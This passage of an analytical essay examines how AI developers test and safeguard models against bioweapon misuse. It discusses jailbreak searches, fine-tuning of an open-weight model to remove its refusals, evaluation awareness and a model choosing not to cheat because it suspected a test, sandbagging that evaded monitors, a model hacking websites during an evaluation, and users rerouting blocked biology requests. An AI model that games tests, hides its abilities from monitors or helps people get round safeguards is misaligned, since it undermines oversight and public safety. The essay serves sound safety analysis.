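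Brent and McKelvey's evidence shows that the models could give correct instructions. It doesn't show that a novice could follow them, because no novice tried, and it doesn't show uplift, because nobody attempted the same task with only the internet. The case of the Norwegian bomber is ambiguous too. He built his bomb in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, which suggests that determined people can learn such things without a model. His case was also chosen because he succeeded, and it involved explosives rather than viruses.

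The Active Site laboratory trial found no clear gain for novices using newer models. This result counts against the strongest reading of Brent and McKelvey's claim, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

The two pairs agree more about tacit knowledge than they seem to. Ho and Berg also suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists don't rank it far above the other obstacles. Neither assessment gives a developer grounds to say that a current leading model can't help someone make a known biological weapon.

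### What a threshold adds

A test score means little until someone has decided what to do about it. A developer can set a threshold by stating in advance which result would make it add safeguards or delay a release, and outsiders can then check whether it kept its word. If it sets no threshold, it can wait to see the score and then explain why it is acceptable.

In 2025, Ho and Berg found only one developer, Anthropic, that published thresholds for individual biology tests. Anthropic has since moved away from treating each threshold as a simple yes or no. *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the policy adopted in February 2026 puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk. The change is reasonable, since no single score can establish whether a model is dangerous, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say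 that the company has broken a commitment.

### The new threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold itself. It had applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel chemical or biological weapons. The Next Web reports that it now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In a short note on the new version of its policy, Anthropic says the revision is meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

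There is a reasonable case for the change. A model that reads papers quickly and writes good code significantly helps almost any biologist, so the old wording might have covered every useful scientific model. If a weapons programme's main obstacle is a shortage of specialists, it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace them.

In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced groups working on novel weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, the company thought its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, such models might well have met the old threshold. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold would have found the same answer in both reports, although the company's view of their abilities had changed a good deal.

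Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a model replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A team that already has experts might still benefit greatly if a model let them work several times faster. He also objects to how developers change their rules. He thinks they should sometimes be able to relax a threshold, but that the bar for doing so should be much higher, particularly when a decision is pending. Anthropic's new wording took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the date on its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

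He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it crosses none. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far. But on this view the public is relying on the companies' judgement at the time, and the published thresholds add little.

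Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November shows how much the wording matters. Teams of experts worked with the model on two research problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, which is more than seven times as long if a working day is eight hours. The corresponding estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days.

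Most people would call that significant help. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as overestimating how original an idea was. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold because it had not replaced the experts. Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal a dangerous model in advance.

### How developers test safeguards

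For models that might help novices, the more important question is whether the safeguards work. Anthropic pays outside hackers to attack its classifiers, lets government testers do the same, has its own red team, and searches for published jailbreaks. Developers can also use other AI models as attackers, which is much cheaper than hiring people.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers in two ways. It first used a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Newer models tend to do well on such a set because their developers know the attacks and can train against them. OpenAI reduced this problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

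The other test used attackers that adapt to the model's answers over a conversation. OpenAI gave them a budget of n attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This is closer to real misuse, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

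1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Astra did better than earlier models in both tests. OpenAI ran the tests without its production classifiers, so the results cover only one layer of protection. The full system should be harder to defeat, and a real attacker making 100 attempts would also risk losing their account.

A high blocking rate may apply to only one kind of attack. In mid-2026 a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the known problem, but little evidence about how the classifier would handle the next technique, which someone would probably design with it in mind.

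### What "no known universal jailbreak" means

A developer can truthfully say that it knows of no universal jailbreak after either a weak search or a thorough one, so the value of the statement depends on how hard anyone has looked. Suppose there is an even chance that one exists. If a search that would find an existing jailbreak 20% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls from 50% to 44%. If the search would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

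Some testers are much better than others at finding jailbreaks. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August risk report that the UK AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks far more effectively than the company's other channels, including its bug bounty. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could find. A developer that never gave such testers access would probably know of fewer jailbreaks, so its safeguards would look better on paper.

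Anthropic seems to recognise this weakness. It plans to improve its internal red team until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty programme participants combined, but it has tied this goal to the arrival of models that can automate AI research.

Developers could make their claims more informative by publishing how many of the same jailbreaks separate teams find. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If one team finds ten jailbreaks, another finds eight, and two are the same, then the second team found a fifth of the first team's jailbreaks. Its eight are therefore perhaps a fifth of all the jailbreaks that exist. The total would then be about 40, with 24 still unknown. The true number could be higher, since both teams are likely to find the easy ones. Even a rough estimate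 like this would be more useful than a statement that all known jailbreaks have been fixed.

An attacker also may not need a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects a novice to need many answers. Mowshowitz objects that someone might be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case a single good answer could make a large difference.

### Why a test may understate a model's ability

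A low score is reassuring only if the test brought out the model's full ability. Doing this is called elicitation, and it can involve removing the model's refusals, giving it better tools or training it further on the task. If testers do it badly, they will measure less ability than an attacker could eventually get from the model. Ho and Berg complain that developers often don't disclose what elicitation they used or whether it was sufficient.

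A model may also show signs of recognising that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may then behave differently. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found such signs in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports. In its August risk report, Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

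Telling a model what a test is for can change the result substantially. In an experiment that Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The model cheated much less when the researchers presented a coding task as a test for cheating, and its written reasoning often showed that it had chosen not to cheat in order to pass the test.

For misuse, the worry is that a model might deliberately do badly on a biology test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected by its monitors. However, the company had instructed the model to evade them, and these results give no sign that Astra hid its knowledge of biology on its own initiative. Evaluation awareness could also make safeguards look better than they are, if a model refuses harmful requests more often when it suspects a test.

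These problems make a low score less reassuring. In the earlier example, a dangerous model had a 5% chance of scoring low. If poor elicitation or sandbagging raised that to 30%, the chance that a low-scoring model was dangerous would rise from 3% to 16%.

Testers also make ordinary mistakes. In one Anthropic evaluation, the model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, according to Mowshowitz. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

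### OpenAI's worst-case study

Elicitation matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

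They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data, including protocols with deliberate errors for it to find.

The released model scored zero on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about what the model knew. The model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even with the extra training.

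Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. Across four tests run with SecureBio, including the VCT, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached High. OpenAI then released the original model.

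The study is good evidence that the release added little to what attackers could already download. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched OpenAI's gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competing models, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. This makes it more convincing that the marginal risk was small.

It is weaker evidence that the model was safe in absolute terms, because that conclusion depends on o3 being below the threshold, and o3 had scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). AI Lab Watch's doubts about o3-pro, a version of o3, also apply here.

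The study also did not find a true upper limit. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of it because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. Attackers can also use methods invented after August 2025, because the model will remain available as long as people keep copies of it.

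Wallace and colleagues warn developers against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of open releases could each add a little risk until the latest model is highly dangerous. Developers have continued to release stronger open models. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but OpenAI's experiment shows that such a figure is a poor guide to safety once a capable attacker has the parameters.

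## What deployed systems have shown

In February 2026, Anthropic published a rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It revised the rating in August after discovering that its classifiers had not been running on part of its traffic.

### The argument in February

Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It argued that its weaker models could do little to help an attacker even without safeguards. For its stronger models, it relied on the assumption that a non-expert would need weeks or months of help, and so would need a dependable way past the classifiers. Anthropic considered eight ways of getting such help and redacted one. The table lists the other seven.

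| Route | Why Anthropic thought it rare or unlikely |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search | The company knew of none since May 2025 |
| A universal jailbreak that the attacker discovers alone | More than 100 hackers a month look for them and find few, and most seem to make the answers worse |
| A jailbreak bought on the black market | The seller would have to keep it from anyone who might report it, and the purchase could expose the buyer |
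| A trusted customer's exemption or stolen access key | Anthropic vets and monitors these customers and searches for leaked keys |
| Theft of the model's parameters | Most attackers could not defeat the security |
| A stolen copy that the thief makes widely available | Anthropic would probably notice and shut it down |
| Harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | The classifiers are designed to limit this |

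Anthropic thought a public jailbreak was the most likely route to misuse, and it had its best evidence about that route. Its paid hackers and outside testers had found jailbreaks in private, and the company had fixed all but the newest. It also paid investigators to search hidden parts of the internet. They found no universal jailbreaks, though Anthropic admitted that the investigators might have failed to get into the places where people trade them.

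In this argument, Anthropic assumed that its classifiers were running unless an attacker defeated them or it had granted an exemption. In a footnote, it wrote that a period with its output classifiers down would be worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, but that it expected such outages to be rare. To look for faults, it regularly sent the same test prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and checked that the classifiers blocked the same content on each.

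### Eleven months without classifiers

When Anthropic published this argument, the classifiers had already been off for about nine months on some traffic that those tests did not cover. This traffic came from outside contractors, who converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The classifiers did not run on any of it from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the August risk report.

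A software flag meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the system kept no record of suspicious exchanges and sent none to reviewers. As with the tsunami at Fukushima, one cause disabled several protections at once, including the logging that should have revealed the failure.

Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It had considered ordinary users, who faced the classifiers, and exempt customers, whom it vetted itself. The contractors on those platforms belonged to neither group and outnumbered the exempt customers outside government by about five to one. They were vetted by outside vendors, many of which had no screening that could stop even the attackers in Anthropic's known-weapons category. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with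 a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

The company had also scaled back offline monitoring, in which a slower and potentially more accurate classifier checks conversations afterwards. It said in February that it had not found the results useful enough to make this a priority. Such monitoring might have exposed the gap much sooner if it had covered the contractors.

Anthropic's argument failed because it left out a route to misuse, and more work on the routes it had listed would not have revealed the omission. Nothing in the disclosure showed that its evidence about jailbreaks was wrong. The omission is a real example of the argument error that Ord and colleagues described.

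Anthropic now rates the risk as "low" and says it was already "low" in February. Yet it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the risk in the real world. These judgements are compatible if the higher rating mainly reflects possible faults that the company has not found. Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and he accepts a rating of low but not negligible for now. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a gap like this one rather than a jailbreak.

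### The search for misuse

Without logs, Anthropic had to go back to the conversations themselves. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent through the platforms during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. All but 62 of the rest came from contractors' red-teaming exercises. The number of red-teaming transcripts was therefore:

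1,197 − 757 − 62 = 378

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes.

This is good evidence against open, widespread misuse. Sonnet 5 flagged hundreds of direct requests from red-teamers, so if dozens of contractors had openly asked for help with a weapon, it would probably have caught some of them.

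The evidence from the red-teaming transcripts is weaker. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in a sample of 30 rules out only a misuse rate above about 10%, or about 38 of the 378. Red-teaming was also the job Anthropic thought an attacker might take. An attacker's questions would have looked much like everyone else's, so staff might have missed them even if they had read every transcript.

The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation. Suppose it catches only half of them, and an attacker needed 20. If each conversation had an independent chance of slipping through, the chance that it missed all 20 would be about one in a million:

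0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

The search is more convincing if attackers need months of help. But someone who disguised a weapons project as vaccine research would probably use the same disguise every time. If Sonnet 5 missed it once, it might well miss it 20 times, so the chance of missing the whole project could be close to one half. Because Sonnet 5 checked what people had written, it could also have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

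Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the conversations were mostly short. But the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, far more than the dozens of answers a novice is supposed to need, and one of them could have spread a project over many short chats. The security blog ai.rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days for a similar reason: the requests in a weapons project may look harmless one at a time.

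A better reason to think the gap did no harm is that very few people want to commit mass murder with a pathogen. If one person in a million did, the chance that 50,000 contractors included at least one would be about 5%. That person would also have had to discover the gap and then succeed in the laboratory. This reasoning doesn't depend on Sonnet 5's accuracy, but it would apply equally to a company with no classifiers, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work.

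### Contractors with unauthorised access

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip about another failure on the same platforms. Some data labellers working for its vendors had found a flaw that let them get an API key, a code that lets software use the models. They then used the key for more than their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers.

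Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took the model's parameters or reached customer data. The company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were probably not working on biological weapons. He would worry far more about distillation, which means training another model on this model's outputs.

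Anthropic had stolen keys on its list in February, so it had considered this kind of failure. But it relied on vetting its trusted customers and searching for leaked keys, and these contractors were not customers. The company responded quickly, but the access lasted for weeks because nobody at Anthropic knew about it. A developer that promises rapid repairs also has to show that it will notice the problem.

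### The biological cases of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describing five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

In May a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer service.

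Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then made it send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. If that is right, the safeguards worked as Anthropic had argued in February, because they blocked the strong models and the weak ones added little.

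The classifiers largely let the other three projects through. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The proposal aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims, and one asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and these projects fell outside that purpose.

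All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Some researchers may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists employed by the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical areas it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. Safety would then depend more on vetting, which had been inadequate for the contractors.

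These cases are more informative about well-resourced users than about the novices considered in the known-weapons rating. None of the five cases involved an amateur trying to make a known pathogen, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic chose them because they were notable and novel, so they are not representative. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

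Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance, though it does not take the cases as a sign that an attack is imminent.

The September report's clearest case of sustained help with a weapon involved a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude at once, each in a different role, to write guidance software for rockets. The group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. After a test firing apparently failed, the group returned within hours to ask Claude why.

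The Yemeni group returned for help again and again, as Anthropic had assumed a biological attacker would, and got much of it despite the safeguards. Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers for weapons development. The case is weak evidence of how well its biological classifiers work.

### What monitoring cannot see

Developers also publish enforcement totals. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of all kinds, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Neither figure is specific to biology. Such totals don't show what share of the misuse a company caught, and a rise could mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

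Skilled users are the hardest to catch. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually not very sophisticated. Others hide behind resellers or use services with zero data retention, where the provider keeps no copy of the conversation. Only one misuse case in the September report, a case of distillation, involved the Fable or Mythos models. That may reflect stronger safeguards, but Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 only in June, so that model was available for a small part of the period the report covers.

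A request that one company's system blocks can also be sent to another company's model. Anthropic's classifier worked as intended when it blocked a question from the chikungunya platform, but the platform then passed the question to another company's model, so the scientist might still have got an answer. If the other model was open-weight and ran on the user's own computer, nobody could monitor it.

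Distillation adds to this problem. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. It says its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and in its own research such a model could help users reach dangerous biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology. Anthropic has tried to make its outputs less useful for copying. ai.rud.is reports that these measures clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyber abilities but had mixed results for biology.

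Harm may also come long after a model gives advice. Suppose an attacker needs 18 months to turn that advice into a weapon. If no attack had occurred by December 2026, that would be evidence only about advice given before June 2025. Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025, so the evidence would cover almost none of the period in which developers have relied on such safeguards.

Anthropic tries to fill some of these gaps with indirect evidence. One worry is that an attacker could plant instructions in material read by an AI agent that is exempt from the classifiers, and so hijack the agent. The company argues that if this worked reliably, thieves would already be using it to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and no large scheme like this is known to have succeeded. Studying a common crime is a clever way to learn about a rarer one, but thieves might also ignore hijacking because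 they have easier options. For example, the September report describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks and networks with thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### What candour and silence show

Mowshowitz viewed Anthropic somewhat more favourably after reading the August report, although much of its news was bad. He had expected mistakes at least as serious, but had not expected the company to publish them all. He adds that his view holds only if Anthropic did not leave out the worst ones.

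This is sound reasoning about Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't show that the company's ratings are reliable. The same disclosure shows that Anthropic can be sincere and still overlook a serious fault for eleven months. Readers therefore have reason to trust the incidents it reports more and its estimates of total risk less.

Anthropic deserves only limited credit for disclosing the gap, because it did so on 14 August, about four months after the gap ended in April. During those months the public had only the old rating. Critics also faulted other statements by the company. In Congress, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether three hacking incidents during its tests were the only ones. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that section of the February report inadequate to support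 its conclusion.

In covering the September report, ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. Reporting blocked misuse can make a company look vigilant. It is harder to see how Anthropic gained from admitting that its filters had been off for eleven months, so that admission is better evidence of candour.

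Anthropic said it disclosed failures of its safeguards partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. OpenAI and Google have both publicised attempts to distil their models, but The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published a comparable account of safeguard failures.

A developer that has reported no such gap may have looked and found nothing, found one and not disclosed it, or never looked. Its silence makes a gap only slightly less likely, unless it would probably have found and published one, so silence is a poor reason to consider a company safer than Anthropic. A weak search for jailbreaks that finds none is similarly slight evidence that none exist.

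A developer could give much better evidence by listing all the ways people can access its models, including those used by contractors and its own staff, and stating when it last checked that the classifiers were running on each. Outsiders could then see whether it had left any out.

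## Risk models and expert forecasts

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe takes more than a complete list of a developer's filters and their gaps, because someone still has to want to attack, obtain the materials and succeed. A risk model estimates the probability of each step and multiplies these probabilities together. Good data are missing for most steps, so modellers rely heavily on the judgement of experts and practised forecasters.

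### From capability to deaths per year

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, set out such a model for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It covers a single danger, which he calls lone-wolf epidemic terrorism. Up to five people, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, build a virus and start an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model has six inputs:

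deaths per year = people × share able to build a virus × share not stopped × share who try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Righetti fills in the model twice, once for a baseline and once for a future in which AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Arrows in the table mark the inputs that AI changes.

| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
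|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to build a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Not stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts a year per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In both cases he gives an attack a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people. His summary labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his totals fit much better if it is the share who get through, so the calculation here reads it that way. For the baseline, the expected number of capable attempts per year is:

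PhDs: 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.0060

Graduates: 20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.00000003 ≈ 0.0020

Others: 200,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.33 × 0.00000001 ≈ 0.0007

That is about one capable attempt every 115 years. A fifth of these attempts would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. With AI coaching, a capable attempt would occur about every 15 years, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 1.4%.

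Righetti's published figures are a little lower, at 0.15% and 1.0%, because he drew each input from a range thousands of times and reported the middle result. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. If AI also helped people find new viruses, the figure would be 50,000 deaths.

In the model's baseline, people with PhDs make about 70% of the capable attempts. With AI coaching, the much larger group of graduates makes more than 60% of them. A developer that vets only professional biologists would then miss most of the capable attempts.

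His ranges are very wide. The 14,000 deaths could be as few as 1,200 or as many as 305,000. A government weighing costs should use the average over this range, not the middle value, and a few very bad possibilities pull the average up. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is nearly 60,000 deaths a year.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The medians were 0.1% a year without the AI coaching and 0.6% with it. The reviewers had Righetti's report in front of them and may have started from his figures, so their agreement with him adds less support than independent estimates would.

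The AI scenario requires a randomised trial to show that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel to judge the AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The Active Site laboratory trial is evidence against a gain this large from mid-2025 models, since a standard calculation from its results puts the largest plausible gain at about seven percentage points.

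### Anthropic's numbers for novel weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that a catastrophe from a novel weapon would require several unlikely events. A well-resourced group would have to try to design one, succeed, and then release it on purpose or by accident. Anthropic called this sequence "highly unlikely" but gave no figures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that there is a 1 to 10% chance that any one actor makes the attempt, a 1 to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20% chance per decade that a finished weapon is used. Its overall estimate ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

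For a single actor, the steps multiply to:

Low: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

High: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Both are a tenth of the overall figures, so the estimate seems to assume about ten actors. Mowshowitz asks how many there are supposed to be but gives no number. Ten is believable if only states count. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. But the total rises in proportion to the number of actors, and with thirty the high figure would be about 1 in 17.

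The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, because two of the steps vary tenfold and one fourfold (10 × 10 × 4). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects such a weapon could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19. If that damage came to $100 trillion, the expected loss would be between $500 million and $200 billion a year. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty, according to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull.

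The estimate reaches the ends of the 400-fold range only if all three steps are at their lowest values or all three are at their highest. If the errors in the three steps are unrelated, some will partly cancel. In that case, treating each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale gives a combined range of about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170, or 35-fold. But the errors are probably related, because an assessor who underestimates what AI can do will underestimate both the chance of success and the number of groups that think an attempt worthwhile.

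The events are also related, so the chance of use, for instance, has to be the chance for the kind of group that would build such a weapon. Multiplying averages over all actors can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, nine cautious actors might each have a 2% chance of trying, a 3% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of using the result, while one determined actor has chances of 32%, 23% and 55%. The averages are 5%, 5% and 10%, and multiplying them for ten actors gives a risk of 1 in 400 per decade. Calculating each actor's risk separately and adding the results gives about 1 in 25, nearly all of it from the determined actor.

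The estimate of a 1 to 10% chance of an attempt is hard to reconcile with the evidence that secret programmes already exist. If three states were already trying, the estimated risk would be between 1 in 670 and 1 in 17 per decade. Anthropic could answer that running a weapons programme is different from trying to make something far worse than COVID-19, and that many states with programmes may have no use for a weapon that would also kill their own people.

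Mowshowitz finds the figure for use "crazy low", particularly for accidents. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union shows that a programme can cause deaths without anyone deciding to attack. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as a cautious upper limit when the threat model is so uncertain. He is right about that, because the top of a range covers only the doubts its authors thought of.

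His most useful objection is that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. Righetti ran his model with and without the AI coaching, so it can show what AI contributes, which a single range can't.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. With safeguards in place, the median expert's estimate fell to 0.4%.

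The experts therefore expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk:

(1.5 − 0.4) ÷ (1.5 − 0.3) ≈ 0.92

This is encouraging, but the 0.4% assumes that screening of synthetic DNA orders is mandatory and that capable models stay proprietary and resist jailbreaks. No single company can bring about these conditions. Strong open-weight models were already available in 2026, so the second condition is not met and the 0.4% does not apply.

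| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone-wolf epidemic, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15%, or 1.0% with AI coaching |
| His reviewers | The same | 0.1%, or 0.6% with AI coaching |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Any human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3%, or 1.5% with capable AI, or 0.4% with safeguards as well |
| Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reports it | Novel weapon far worse than COVID-19 | 0.0005% to 0.2% |

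Most experts in the survey thought that models would not meet the test condition until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already met it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a yearly risk of 1.5% once a model had met the condition. But they may have imagined that a model with such a score would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

The institute's later forecasts about the Active Site trial fit this reading. They linked a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only a doubling of the risk, whereas the 2025 experts had linked a score on a written test to a fivefold rise in risk. This difference suggests that the 1.5% should carry less weight than a figure tied to laboratory results, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups answered different questions.

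### Why the forecasts are hard to score

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check hundreds of such days within a few years, but no one can check a forecast of a 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that quickly. Over ten years, the chance of no epidemic is 97% if the true yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely favour the lower figure. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the record to be 20 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

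Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. The experts gave one figure with safeguards and another without, but only one of those conditions will hold. If an epidemic did happen, investigators might never establish whether people had caused it, let alone whether a chatbot had helped, just as experts still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.

Vague definitions can make even high-probability forecasts hard to check. Righetti recounts a survey, published by the US senator Richard Lugar in 2005, in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine. Whether the forecast came true depends on how large an attack must be to count. Righetti also mentions two analysts of nuclear terrorism who used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions, and neither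 can be shown to be wrong.

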